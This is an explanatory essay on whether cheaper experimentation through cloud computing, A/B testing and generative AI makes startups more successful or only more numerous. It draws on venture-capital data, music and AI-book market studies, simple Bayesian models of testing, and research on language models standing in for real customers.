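# Does cheaper experimentation make new ventures more successful, or only more numerous?

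## The question, and why startup outcomes are so uneven

A startup is a new company built around an idea that nobody has yet shown will make money. Finding out is expensive because somebody has to build at least part of the product, run it and put it in front of customers. Economists who study startups call this experimentation, and it has become much cheaper over the past twenty years, especially for software. This may help more new ventures succeed, because founders learn sooner which ideas are bad. Or it may just let more people start companies, with most failing as before and about the same small number becoming very successful.

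The cost of experimentation is the money and time a founder needs to reach the first informative result about an idea. It differs from the cost of building the company, and the two have not changed together.

### Three drops in cost

Rented computing came first. In August 2006 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the retailer's computing arm, opened a trial of EC2, a service that let customers hire a virtual server by the hour; the date comes from AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2*. The price in the launch post, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Beta*, was 10 cents an hour for a modest machine, so a founder who left one running all month paid about $72. Jeff Barr, who wrote the post, compared this with the developer in a dorm room who would once have had to max out the credit cards or remortgage a house just to see whether an idea worked. (Barr was selling the thing, but the basic point holds. Before EC2 a founder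 had to pay in advance for enough servers to handle a crowd that might never turn up.)

The saving is often given as a fall from $5 million to under $50,000. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) attributes these figures to unnamed industry observers and applies them to the cost of setting up an internet firm, which fell because of free open-source software as well as the cloud. A year later, *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) applied the same figures to the first test of an idea, which is narrower than setting up a firm. The hundredfold fall is therefore a rough guess, and it is not clear exactly which cost fell that far.

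Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, have better evidence. They compared startups in sectors that could make heavy use of AWS with startups in sectors that couldn't, before and after 2006. First rounds of venture capital (money that professional investors put into young companies in exchange for shares) shrank by 20% on average in the sectors that gained most from the cloud. This is far less than 99%, presumably because a first round pays for salaries as well as servers, and because the cheapest tests stopped needing venture capital and so dropped out of the data.

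Among startups that lasted three years or more, the total they raised did not change. Ewens and colleagues point out that renting a server costs more per unit than owning one. But renting in the cloud let founders put off the large bill until they knew whether they had customers. Dropbox started in 2007 and kept its files on Amazon's machines until 2015, when it was big enough to save money by moving to its own hardware.

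The second drop in cost came from software for A/B tests, which show two versions of something to randomly chosen users and compare what they do. In May 2011 Optimizely, a startup that sold a testing tool for websites, charged from $17 to $359 or more a month, according to Xconomy's *Hunting HiPPOs* (2011). In March 2017 Google made its own tool, Optimize, free to everyone, as VentureBeat's *Google Optimize AB testing tool launches out of beta* (2017) reported. Comparing those two prices gives a misleading picture of the fall in cost, because Google already offered an older testing tool for free when Optimizely's most popular plan cost $79 a month. Optimizely still signed up more users, according to its co-founder Dan Siroker, who was interviewed for Xconomy's *Optimizely's Assault on the One-Size-Fits-All Web*.

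Customers were paying to avoid the labour of testing. In Small Business Computing's *Simplify A/B Test Marketing for Your Website*, Siroker's pitch was that businesses thought they had to hire a full-time consultant, and that Optimizely let them point and click instead. Labour remained the obstacle even when the software was free. In *This is not a test*, which announced the free version, Google reported a survey in which 45% of small and medium businesses did no A/B testing on their websites, most often because they lacked staff or know-how. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, divide experimentation into coming up with alternatives, testing them, and acting on the result, and A/B tools cut the cost of only the testing.

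The third drop in cost came from generative AI, which made it cheaper to build a product to test. Renting a server for 10 cents an hour didn't help founders who couldn't write code. After OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, people with no technical training could get code, screen designs and sales copy by asking for them. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, treat that release as the moment when the barriers fell, though they don't estimate how much cheaper building became. They count launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. Some of that increase probably came from founders who had a new technology to build products around, so it is only a rough measure of the effect of cheaper building.

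Other industries benefited less. Cloud computing did little for companies developing drugs or medical devices, and renewable energy firms still have to build at large scale to show that their technology pays. But the savings can be enormous when a company can run a test on a computer instead. TerraPower, a nuclear startup that Bill Gates funds, simulates the inside of a reactor on supercomputers before anyone builds one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf put the cost of a test reactor at up to $4 billion.

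### What founders do when they test

Ines, a hypothetical founder who used to manage a bakery, thinks households would pay to have bakeries' unsold bread delivered at closing time. The full service needs an app, drivers and contracts with fifty bakeries, and would cost her $300,000. An experiment is any step she takes to learn whether the idea is worth pursuing before she pays for it in full.

Ines starts with one web page, three bakeries and her own car. This is a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest version she can offer to customers in order to learn from them. The term comes from the "lean startup" method, which the entrepreneurs Steve Blank and Eric Ries popularised. Contigiani and Levinthal, in *Situating the construct of lean start-up*, add that building an MVP means stating the assumptions behind the business and looking for evidence against them. Ines assumes that people want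 day-old bread in the evening and will pay enough to cover the petrol. She can partly test both assumptions in three weeks with $600.

Her page gets a fair number of visitors, so she runs an A/B test on the price. A random half see $12 a week, and the rest see $4 a bag. Because the split is random, a difference in sign-ups too large to be chance must come from the offer.

Most households lose interest after a fortnight. A café on her route, however, has started buying forty loaves a day for toast. Ines drops the households and sells to cafés, which is a pivot: a substantial change to a venture's product, customers or business model. Ries's phrase for it, which Contigiani and Levinthal quote, is a "change in strategy without a change in vision". She is still in the business of surplus bread. If the cafés won't cover her costs either, she may decide to stop pursuing the idea, and that decision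 is termination. (Investors can force the same end by refusing the next round of money, and in venture capital they often do.)

Ines would then appear in a table of startup outcomes as one failure, just as she would if she had spent the $300,000 first.

### How uneven the results are

Kerr and colleagues studied US startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009, comparing what investors put into each with what they got back from a sale, a stock-market listing or bankruptcy. About 55% lost money for investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of all the money returned. The researchers had to guess some of the values. Where the price of an acquisition was undisclosed, for instance, they assumed 1.5 times cost, but the pattern held under a wide range of other assumptions. William Sahlman's earlier count of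 investments by eleven venture firms was similar, with 64% losing money and 8% generating about 60% of the return.

Founders bear more risk than their investors, because an investor holds many companies and a founder holds one. Hall and Woodward (2010) found, in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, that founders of venture-backed companies received an average of $5.8 million in cash on exit. Almost three-quarters received nothing, so the rest averaged more than $20 million, and a few got over a billion. They estimated that, for a founder with a fairly standard dislike of risk, starting such a company was worth only slightly more than a safe salaried job.

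Outcomes have this shape partly because a backer can lose no more than the stake, while nothing caps the gain. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by the time it sold in 2005 the holding was worth more than $4 billion. Whole portfolios are lopsided because investors can't identify the Googles beforehand. If they could, they would fund nothing else. Kerr and colleagues studied a successful venture firm whose partners had scored each deal when they first invested, and found a correlation of 0.1 between those scores and the eventual returns, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Investors therefore start many ventures with small sums, stop funding those whose early results disappoint, and invest much more in those that look promising, which widens the gap between the two groups.

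All these figures describe venture-backed firms, a small and unusual group. Of the more than 500,000 firms that start in the US each year, about 1,000 get venture capital. The figures are also old, which is useful here. The data in Kerr and colleagues stop three years after EC2 opened, so they mostly show how uneven outcomes were before testing became cheap.

### Three meanings of "more successful"

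When people say that cheap testing makes startups more successful, they may mean that the success rate (the share of ventures that reach some stated result) is higher, that the number of successes is larger, or that the biggest successes, the top tail, have become bigger. The numbers below are invented, and "success" here means a sale at any price.

| Case | Started | Closed with nothing | Sold for $5m | Large sales | Success rate | Total value |
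|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 36 | 4 at $100m each | 40% | $580m |
| More entry | 300 | 240 | 56 | 4 at $100m each | 20% | $680m |
| Wider spread | 100 | 75 | 17 | 8 at $100m each | 25% | $885m |
| Concentration | 100 | 60 | 39 | 1 at $385m | 40% | $580m |

With more entry (more public starts of new ventures), 200 extra founders try weaker ideas. Successes rise from 40 to 60, the success rate halves, and the best outcomes stay the same. These figures could accurately be described as either a boom or a collapse.

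Real ventures diverge in the same way. Kerr and colleagues matched venture-backed firms that started between 1986 and 1997 with other new firms of the same industry, year and size. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed firms had shut, against 66% of the others. Yet the surviving venture-backed firms employed 3.64 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed only two-thirds of their group's original number. Some of this gap must come from which firms investors chose, not from anything they did afterwards. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf even suggest that a high number of failed startups may be a sign that investors are willing to back radical ideas.

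Some measures can't capture all three kinds of success. Product Hunt ranks each day's launches, and the top ten has ten places however many products compete for them. Average launches per day rose from about 80 in 2022 to about 113 in 2023, so the average chance of a top-ten place would have fallen from roughly 12% to 9% even if no product had got worse. Kim and colleagues can still use such data to study who holds the places, and they find that teams hold a growing share.

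The last two rows of the table, a wider spread and concentration, are easy to confuse because a handful of ventures accounts for most of the value in both. With a wider spread, more ventures end up at both extremes and fewer in the middle, so failures rise from 60 to 75 and $100 million sales from four to eight. Better information could cause this if founders with poor ideas quit sooner and founders with good ones grew faster, and the A/B testing results in Koning and colleagues somewhat resemble this pattern. Concentration can happen without any extra failures. One venture takes what four used to share, perhaps by winning over its rivals' customers, and a newcomer's chance of a large sale drops from 4% to 1%. The wider spread would have raised that chance to 8%.

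An investor who owned a share of all 100 ventures would be about 50% richer under the wider spread and no better off under concentration. Ines owns only one venture, so the wider spread gives her twice the chance of a fortune and a 75% chance of nothing.

The share of value held by the top 5% of ventures does not separate these cases well. It is 70% both at the starting point and under concentration, because the largest venture gains exactly what the others in the top 5% lose. Under the wider spread it falls to 56%, although there are twice as many large successes.

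## Why cheaper tests bring in more ideas, and weaker ones

Ines spent $600 to learn that households tire of day-old bread. If she could only have found out by spending $300,000 on the full service, she would probably have stayed at the bakery. A cheaper first test therefore leads people to try ideas they would otherwise have skipped, and most of these are weaker than the ones people were already trying.

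### When a test is worth paying for

A founder pays *c* to test an idea. With probability *p* the idea passes, and she then invests *I* to build a venture worth *V*. If the idea fails, she stops and has lost only *c*. On average the test earns her the chance of passing times the gain from building, so it is worth running when

p(V − I) > c

Dividing both sides by V − I gives the entry threshold, c/(V − I). An idea is worth testing only if *p*, its chance of passing, exceeds this threshold. When *c* falls, the threshold falls in proportion. Ideas above the old threshold were already worth testing, so the ideas added all fall below it.

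Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use an example to show how much a test can be worth. A startup needs $11 million to build and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so backing it outright loses $1 million on average. Now add an early test that brings good news one time in ten. After good news the chance of success is 10%, and after bad news it is zero, so the overall chance is still 1%. But the investor now pays the $11 million only after good news, when the startup is worth $100 million on average. That is a gain of $89 million one time in ten, so the investor should be willing to pay up to $8.9 million for the test. The test is worth that much, even for a startup that wasn't worth $11 million, because it saves the investor $11 million in the nine cases out of ten where the startup would fail.

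A test is worth nothing if the venture's odds of success are the same after good news as after bad. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) formalize this in a two-stage model in *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation*, where a test's value depends on how far apart its two possible results leave the value of the venture. They give the example of a project that has only a 20% chance of passing its first stage but, if it passes, a 99% chance of working. Cheap tests help most with ideas like this, which look unlikely to succeed but can be settled quickly.

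Suppose that building a successful venture brings a gain (V − I) of $10 million. Founders have 100 strong ideas, each with a 10% chance of passing the test, and 1,000 long shots, each with a 1% chance. Assume the test never errs, though real ones do. If a test costs $500,000, the threshold for trying an idea is a 5% chance of passing, so founders test only the strong ideas. If it costs $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.5% and they test all 1,100.

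| | Test costs $500,000 | Test costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 100 | 1,100 |
| Successes | 10 | 20 |
| Success rate | 10% | 1.8% |
| Gain from successes | $100m | $200m |
| Spent on tests | $50m | $55m |
| Net value | $50m | $145m |

The success rate drops by more than four-fifths because the average now includes the long shots. The strong ideas pass as often as before. The number of successes doubles, and net value nearly triples. Of the $95 million improvement, $45 million is money saved on testing the strong ideas and $50 million comes from the long shots. Total spending on tests rises by only a tenth, because founders run eleven times as many at a tenth of the price.

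Worse ideas and a wider spread of outcomes both raise the failure rate, so judging whether standards have collapsed also requires looking at how large the successes are. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expected people to look only at the failure rate of startups and wrongly conclude that standards had collapsed.

Some of the added ventures are also bigger bets than any founders tried before. If the test in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's example cost $5.5 million instead of $8.9 million, the venture would be worth trying even at a building cost of $45 million instead of $11 million. Saving $3.4 million on the test covers an extra $34 million of building because the investor pays to build only one time in ten.

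### How large the best one becomes

Every success in the worked example is worth the same, so the best outcome does not change when more people enter. But real successes differ enormously in size. If a founder's result depends partly on luck, more founders means more chances of a very good result. How much this helps depends on how quickly larger successes become rarer.

If the values of ventures follow a bell curve, very high values are rare, so adding more ventures raises the value of the best one only slightly. Suppose ventures are worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The best of 100 would be worth about $15 million, and the best of 1,100 about $16.5 million, which is only a tenth more for eleven times as many ventures.

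In a power law, large outcomes become rare much more slowly. The share of ventures worth more than *x* is (m/x)^a, where *m* is the smallest value and *a* is the tail index; a lower index means a heavier tail. The best of *n* ventures tends to sit near the value that one venture in *n* exceeds. Setting (m/x)^a equal to 1/n and solving for *x* gives m × n^(1/a). The expected best is close to a fixed multiple of that, provided *a* is above 1. With *a* at 1.5 and *m* at $1 million, the expected best of 100 ventures is about $58 million and the expected best of 1,100 is about $285 million. The ratio is 11^(1/1.5), or 4.95. (Rare giants pull these averages up. Half the time the best of 100 would be worth less than $28 million, but that figure grows by the same factor.)

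Startup returns look much more like the power law. If returns for all venture-backed firms followed one, the finding that 6% of the firms produced about half the money returned would imply an index of around 1.3. Eleven times as many entrants would then make the expected best return about six times as large. This is only a rough guide, because more than half the firms lost money, so a power law doesn't hold for all of them.

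The entry threshold implies that newcomers are usually worse than the ventures already there, though the discussion so far assumed they were equally good. The effect on the best outcome depends heavily on how they are worse. If the 1,000 long shots have a tenth of the chance of success but their successes are just as large, the number of successes doubles, as in the table, and with an index of 1.5 the expected best rises by 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.6 times. If instead all the newcomers' results are a tenth the size, including the luckiest, then 1,000 of them raise the expected best only as much as 32 more of the original ventures would (1,000 × 0.1^1.5), which is just 1.2 times.

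The same elevenfold increase in entry could raise results at the top fivefold or hardly at all, depending on whether ideas that look weak beforehand really are weak. Economists have studied this most closely in music and books, where production became cheap and sales are easier to count than the value of private companies.

### Songs: more draws from the same urn

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, consider a record label that releases a song when its expected revenue exceeds its cost. Suppose the cost falls from T to T′. If labels could forecast perfectly, every extra song would earn between T′ and T, and none could outsell the weakest song released before. If labels forecast badly, some of the songs they used to turn down are hits, and releasing more songs means more "draws from an urn", in their phrase.

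The number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008 as recording and distribution went digital. Aguiar and Waldfogel used 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries to estimate how much listeners liked each song. They then forecast the appeal of that year's new American songs from information a label could have had in advance, such as the artist's past sales. The forecast explained about a third of the variation in appeal. To simulate a market in which costs had never fallen, they removed the two-thirds of new songs with the poorest forecasts and calculated the resulting loss of consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

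The loss was $10.1 million. When they instead removed the two-thirds that turned out to be least popular, the loss was $0.5 million. The extra songs were therefore worth almost 20 times as much to listeners as they would have been if labels could have predicted which songs would be popular. Both sums are small compared with American recorded music sales of $7 billion that year, partly because the exercise removes only one year's new songs and leaves a huge back catalogue in place.

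The ratio hardly changed when they varied their assumptions about demand, but it depends heavily on how well labels can forecast sales. Talent scouts presumably have information that a regression on past sales leaves out, and the more they have, the smaller the gain. Startups seem harder to predict than songs. The correlation between forecast and result was about 0.57 for the songs and 0.1 for the venture partners in Kerr and colleagues' study. However, those partners scored only deals they had already chosen, which excludes the obviously weak ones and makes the rest harder to rank.

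Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016) found in *Even the losers get lucky sometimes* that new artists and artists on independent labels, who have modest prospects at release, accounted for a growing share of the best-selling songs.

However, entry responded fairly weakly to cost. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the cost of a release had to fall about a hundredfold, from roughly $1,800 to $19, to triple the number of songs. They base these costs on the expected first-year revenue of the least promising song released. The worked example above, in which entry rises elevenfold when cost falls tenfold, may overstate the response.

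### Books: more draws from a worse urn

Digital recording made it cheaper to release a song without changing the song much. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, write part or all of a book, so they can change the quality of books as well as their number. Books are therefore a closer parallel than music to founders who have AI build their product.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that monthly releases of new e-books on Amazon stayed near 100,000 until the middle of 2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. They also checked previews of about 48,000 titles with a program that detects AI-written text. The share with some AI text was close to zero through 2022 and rose above 60% during 2025.

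Reimers and Waldfogel measured each book's usage by its number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Within the same category and month, books containing AI had 61% fewer ratings than the others. As releases grew, average usage fell, and so did usage at any given percentile. Yet the 500th most popular book in a category each month became more popular than before, because there were so many more books. For the top 200 in each category and month, they could not detect any improvement.

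This weakens the case that cheap entry produces bigger hits by sheer numbers. If AI books had the same spread of outcomes as human ones, scaled down by 61%, then with a tail index of 1.5, adding two AI books for every human one should still have raised the best book's outcome by about 30%. No such gain appeared, so the AI books probably had a thinner top tail as well as a lower average.

Most of the gap came from differences in who used the tools. More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before. Among those established authors, the less successful were more likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained. In one extreme case, an author had 456 titles in their data, with 37 reader ratings in total.

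The gap is also shrinking. No AI books reached the highest levels of usage in 2023, but some had by 2025, so the flat result for the top 200 may not last as the models improve.

NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarises an earlier round of the work, separates the effects of quantity and quality. If writers had released the same number of books as before at the new, lower average quality, consumer surplus would have fallen by 13%. Because they released more books, it rose by about 5% instead.

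Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimate of how much language models add to the surplus from books with each revision. In January 2026 they thought the models could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. By May they had compared each year's full list of releases with the non-AI books alone, and estimated gains of 0.4% for 2023, 3% for 2024 and 7% for 2025. The newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the rise as only modest. A 7% gain from a tripling of output is a poor return per book, though the books were cheap to make.

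### When newcomers take customers from others

The table above assumes that a success is worth $10 million no matter how many other ventures succeed. This can't be right for ventures that sell similar things, because customers have limited money and attention.

Suppose each success gains $6 million when there are 20 of them instead of 10. A long shot's expected gain is then $60,000, which still exceeds the $50,000 cost of a test, so its founder still enters. Net value is now $65 million. That is more than the $50 million when tests were expensive, but less than the $95 million if only the strong ideas had used the cheap test. The long shots make $10 million after testing costs but reduce the strong ideas' gains by $40 million. The success rate is still 1.8% and there are still 20 successes, so neither figure reveals this loss. This calculation leaves out any gains to customers from wider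 choice and lower prices.

The size of this effect depends on the market. In the music study, if the extra songs had been as good as the rest, tripling the number of new songs would have cut average revenue per new song by only about 10%, because new songs compete mostly with old ones.

The effect looks larger in genre fiction. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, checked the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published novels on Amazon and matched them to daily sales. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of these books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Part of that difference comes from the sample, which includes only books published since January 2023. The first quarter therefore contains only new releases, while the last contains three years' worth of books, many of them past their peak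 sales. Revenue per book would have dropped somewhat even if no one had used AI.

The comparison of launches is better evidence. It covers books released in 2023 and 2025, and counts each book's revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI titles can't fully explain the decline. Readers may have tired of some genres, but in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and least, revenue per book rose 35% for novels without it.

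This can be true even though Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors active before language models had not been driven out and were publishing more than before from 2024 on, because an author can publish more books and earn less from each. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, found that AI pictures on a large image marketplace crowded out pictures made without AI, while the quality and variety of what people bought went up.

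Crowding affects the top of the market differently from the rest. Books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI were 20% of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample but only 10% of the best-selling 5%. By the end of the period, though, they made up 31% of new arrivals in the genre top 25s, up from almost none. As with Product Hunt's daily top ten, newcomers can take places in a ranking without improving its quality. So these books could climb the rankings even though Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement in the best 200.

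### Founders who expect too much

The entry threshold is also based on the assumption that founders know their odds of success. Many probably don't, and a cheap test makes it easier for them to act on mistaken hopes.

Suppose the worked example also includes 1,000 bad ideas, each with a 0.2% chance of passing. Testing one earns $20,000 on average, less than the $50,000 the test costs. But if the founders think their odds are four times better than they are, they expect to earn $80,000 and enter. If a test cost $500,000, the same optimism would not be nearly enough to make them enter. Their tests cost $50 million and produce two successes worth $20 million in total, so net value falls from $145 million to $115 million. The success rate drops again, from 1.8% to 1.0%, while the number of successes rises by two and the best outcome hardly changes. Over-optimism therefore raises the number of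 failures far more than anything else.

Cheap tests keep the average cost of each of these mistakes to $30,000, but only if the founder stops when the idea fails. Ewens and colleagues note that entrepreneurs seem to strongly prefer continuing whatever the expected value, either because they are overconfident or because they are reasonably trying to prolong the search. If building the venture costs $2 million, a founder who builds it despite a failed test loses as much as forty tests cost.

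## What a cheap test reveals, and what founders do with the result

So far every test has been right, but real tests can be wrong in two ways. Ines's friends might buy day-old bread for a fortnight out of kindness, which would make a bad idea pass. Or her web page might look so amateurish that nobody will type in a card number, which would make a good idea fail. What a founder learns from a result depends on how often each error happens and on how common good ideas were before anyone ran a test.

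### Bayes' rule for business ideas

Take a test that passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If 10 ideas in every 100 are good, 8 of those pass, and so do 18 of the 90 bad ones. That makes 26 passes, of which 8 are good, or 31%. For any starting share of good ideas *g*, the calculation is

P(good, given a pass) = 0.8g / (0.8g + 0.2(1 − g))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. With *g* at 1% instead of 10%, the answer drops from 31% to 4%. Here is the same test applied to the strong ideas and long shots that founders try when testing gets cheap:

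| | 100 strong ideas | 1,000 long shots |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 10 | 10 |
| Good ideas that pass | 8 | 8 |
| Bad ideas that pass | 18 | 198 |
| Chance that an idea is good after a pass | 31% | 4% |
| Chance that an idea is good after a fail | 2.7% | 0.25% |

Eleven times as many bad ideas pass the test by mistake in the second column because there are eleven times as many of them, not because the test is worse.

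This affects whether the long shots are worth testing. Suppose again that building costs $2 million and a good venture is worth $12 million, a gain of $10 million. Building then pays only if the chance of success is above 2/12, or about 17%. A strong idea that passes the test is well above that threshold, but a long shot that passes still has only a 4% chance, so building it would lose $1.5 million on average. A founder who understands this won't build a long shot even after a pass, so she has no reason to pay for the test. The long shots therefore add no value with this test, whereas they added $50 million when tests were perfect and cost $50,000 each.

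She could test again. Each pass multiplies the odds that the idea is good by four (80% divided by 20%), so odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99, then 16 to 99, then 64 to 99, which is a 39% chance. Three passes in a row would justify building. But a founder who plans to build only after three passes gains about $35,000 on average before testing costs, and spends about $63,000 on tests. If each test cost half as much, the average gain would slightly exceed the cost of testing. The plan also works only if the tests err independently, which they wouldn't if she asked the same kind friends three times.

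A harder test would also help. If only 5% of bad ideas passed, one pass would multiply the odds that an idea is good by 16, as much as two passes of the original test. A test that caught every good idea but still passed 20% of the bad ones would multiply the odds by only 5. When good ideas are rare, nearly all the benefit of a better test comes from rejecting more bad ones.

### When a poor product fails

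When a founder tries to sell a rough first version, a sale is good evidence of demand, because few strangers pay for something they don't want. A failure to sell is much weaker evidence, because customers may have wanted the product but disliked this version. A 2025 doctoral dissertation at Harvard calls the consequence the "mediocrity trap".

One of its examples is CellCo, a startup that sold phone coverage in rural areas that the big networks didn't reach. CellCo launched with 2G, an old, slow standard, to prove demand before paying for 3G or 4G. Few people used the network. The company couldn't tell whether rural customers didn't want coverage or wanted something better than 2G. It kept trying to win people over to 2G and eventually shut down.

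In the dissertation's model, a founder has two periods. She begins with a belief μ, the chance that a market for her product exists. Her product has quality *q*, the chance that a customer buys if there is a market. A sale needs both, so its probability is μq. If she makes a sale, she knows the market exists. If she doesn't, Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

μ₁ = μ(1 − q) / (1 − μq)

One failure reduces her belief to zero if the product is perfect (q = 1) and doesn't change it if the product is useless (q = 0).

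Suppose a sale is worth 1, each attempt to sell costs 0.1, and quitting is worth nothing. The founder starts with a 50% belief in her idea. If her product has a quality of 0.9, a failed sale cuts her belief to 9%. A second attempt would bring in 0.08 on average, less than it costs, so she quits. If the quality is only 0.45, a failed sale cuts her belief to 35%. A second attempt would bring in 0.16 on average, so she tries again.

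She would also have tried again after a success, so the customer's answer made no difference to what she did. The two attempts together are worth 0.25, exactly twice the 0.125 that one attempt is worth, so the first had some value as an attempted sale but none as a test. Persisting is rational because it is the best choice given her product, and better judgement would not change what she does.

The founder can instead spend 0.1 in the first period to raise the product's quality by 0.4, and sell only in the second. At a starting quality of 0.45 this is worth 0.23, a little less than selling twice, but more than the 0.20 from selling once and quitting after a failure. A founder who had to quit after one failure would therefore improve the product first. The lean startup method recommends both a minimal product and a quick exit from bad ideas, but in this case the founder starts with a minimal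 product only if she can sell again after a failure.

Cheaper selling makes the trap larger. In the example, a founder whose first attempt has failed will try again if her product's quality is between 0.23 and 0.87. If an attempt costs 0.05 instead of 0.1, the range widens to between 0.11 and 0.94. Cheaper building has the opposite effect. If the improvement costs 0.05, improving first is worth 0.275, which is more than selling twice is worth. Generative AI lowers both the cost of reaching customers, which can leave founders learning less from each failure, and the cost of making a decent product, which should help them learn more.

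The dissertation also follows 1,445 firms for up to five years after founding. These firms sell software components that other companies plug into their websites. The dissertation treats a high ratio of salespeople to new customers as bad news about demand, and developers' accumulated months of work as a measure of product quality. After bad news, firms with less accumulated development were less likely than firms with more to look for new kinds of customer the next year, and less likely to shut down. They also tended to hire more salespeople, though a pattern at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in fourteen. Firms that hired many salespeople in their first two years without enough developers ended up with fewer customers, and fewer reached a value of $1 billion.

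The model is more convincing than this evidence. Developer-months measure spending on a product and may be a poor measure of its quality. A firm can also have many salespeople per new customer because it is hiring ahead of growth. The dissertation checks for that and finds similar results, but the firms chose their own staffing, and something else about them may explain both that choice and the outcome.

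### Asking a language model instead of a customer

The cheapest test replaces customers with a language model. A founder describes a person to the model (age, income, habits), shows it the product and asks whether that person would buy it. Several research groups have compared these simulated customers with real ones.

Simulated customers can give survey answers close to those of real ones. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' answers with 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. Two of the researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive. When asked for a number, the models mostly gave 3, whereas real people mostly chose 4 or 5. So the researchers let the models reply in their own words and scored each reply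 by its similarity to five reference statements. The simulated ratings then agreed with the human ones about 90% as closely as two halves of the human panel agreed with each other.

People who tell a survey they would buy something often don't, so a language model that matched survey answers perfectly would still leave a founder with a survey's weaknesses. Errors in the level of demand can also be expensive. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a study of Chinese consumers, a language model with no extra training predicted 1.197 purchases a month per person at a price of 300 yuan, while the real respondents' answers implied 0.317. A shop that stocked up on the model's forecast would have ordered nearly four times what those answers implied it could sell.

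*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) reports the best results against real purchases. Kim, Baek and Lee gave each simulated shopper the buying history of a real American household and had it shop in a simulated grocery store. A category of goods in the simulated basket turned up in 29.1% of the household's later trips. Replaying one of the household's own old trips did about as well, at 28.8%. The simulation is impressive, but a new venture doesn't have its customers' buying history, and a founder wants to know about a product that nobody has bought yet.

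When the simulated shoppers had only a description of the household and average buying rates for an age group, the simulated differences between groups of households had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.30 with the real ones, compared with 0.13 for a statistical model trained on 383 households. In the Taiwan simulation, which used no local sales data, shoppers who lived far from the store bought 1.30 times as many items per trip as those nearby, and the real ratio was 1.33. The response to prices was also within the range found in studies of real shoppers. So language models seem to contain useful information about how different kinds of people shop, at least for ordinary groceries.

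Models that stand in for shoppers also have biases that real shoppers don't. Kim and colleagues labelled products with letters and found that some models strongly favoured whichever product was labelled A, raising its odds by up to 8.8 times. Even when grey paint hid the products, one model chose the first letter 45.3% of the time, compared with the 9.0% expected if it had chosen evenly. A correction reduced this to 13.9%. Without it, a founder could easily mistake the model's bias for customer demand.

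Predicting the result of an A/B test is harder, because the two versions usually differ by very little. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) compares simulations with 67 past tests of marketing material on a large shopping site. Each simulation used 1,000 simulated customers, each modelled on a real person who had taken part in the test. The simulations predicted the right direction in 70% of tests. Always guessing that the new version would do better was right in 57%, and a rerun of the real test would have matched the original result only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero don't regard the 70% as clear evidence that the simulations can tell good changes from bad, because there were so few tests and so much noise.

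The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly, which made the predicted effects much too large. Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, corrected for this by also simulating a period before each test, when they already knew how real customers had behaved. This cut the squared error about 77-fold in the 16 tests where they tried it. The correction works well for Amazon, but a founder with no customers has no earlier period to check against.

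The most worrying result for someone testing whether an idea is bad is about people who don't buy. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents seeking a match for a grown child. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of them, Chen gave a language model the real exchange so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding.

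Simulated customers were almost exactly as keen as the real ones they were based on when the real customer went on to buy, but 0.4 of a step too keen when the real customer didn't. Real parents wrote "Busy" or "No need", while the simulated ones asked how much it cost. Among non-buyers, 40.1% of the simulated messages showed someone weighing up a purchase, compared with 21.9% of the real ones. Chen then told the model that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This made the simulated non-buyers more realistic but the simulated buyers too cold, because the model still couldn't predict who would lose interest.

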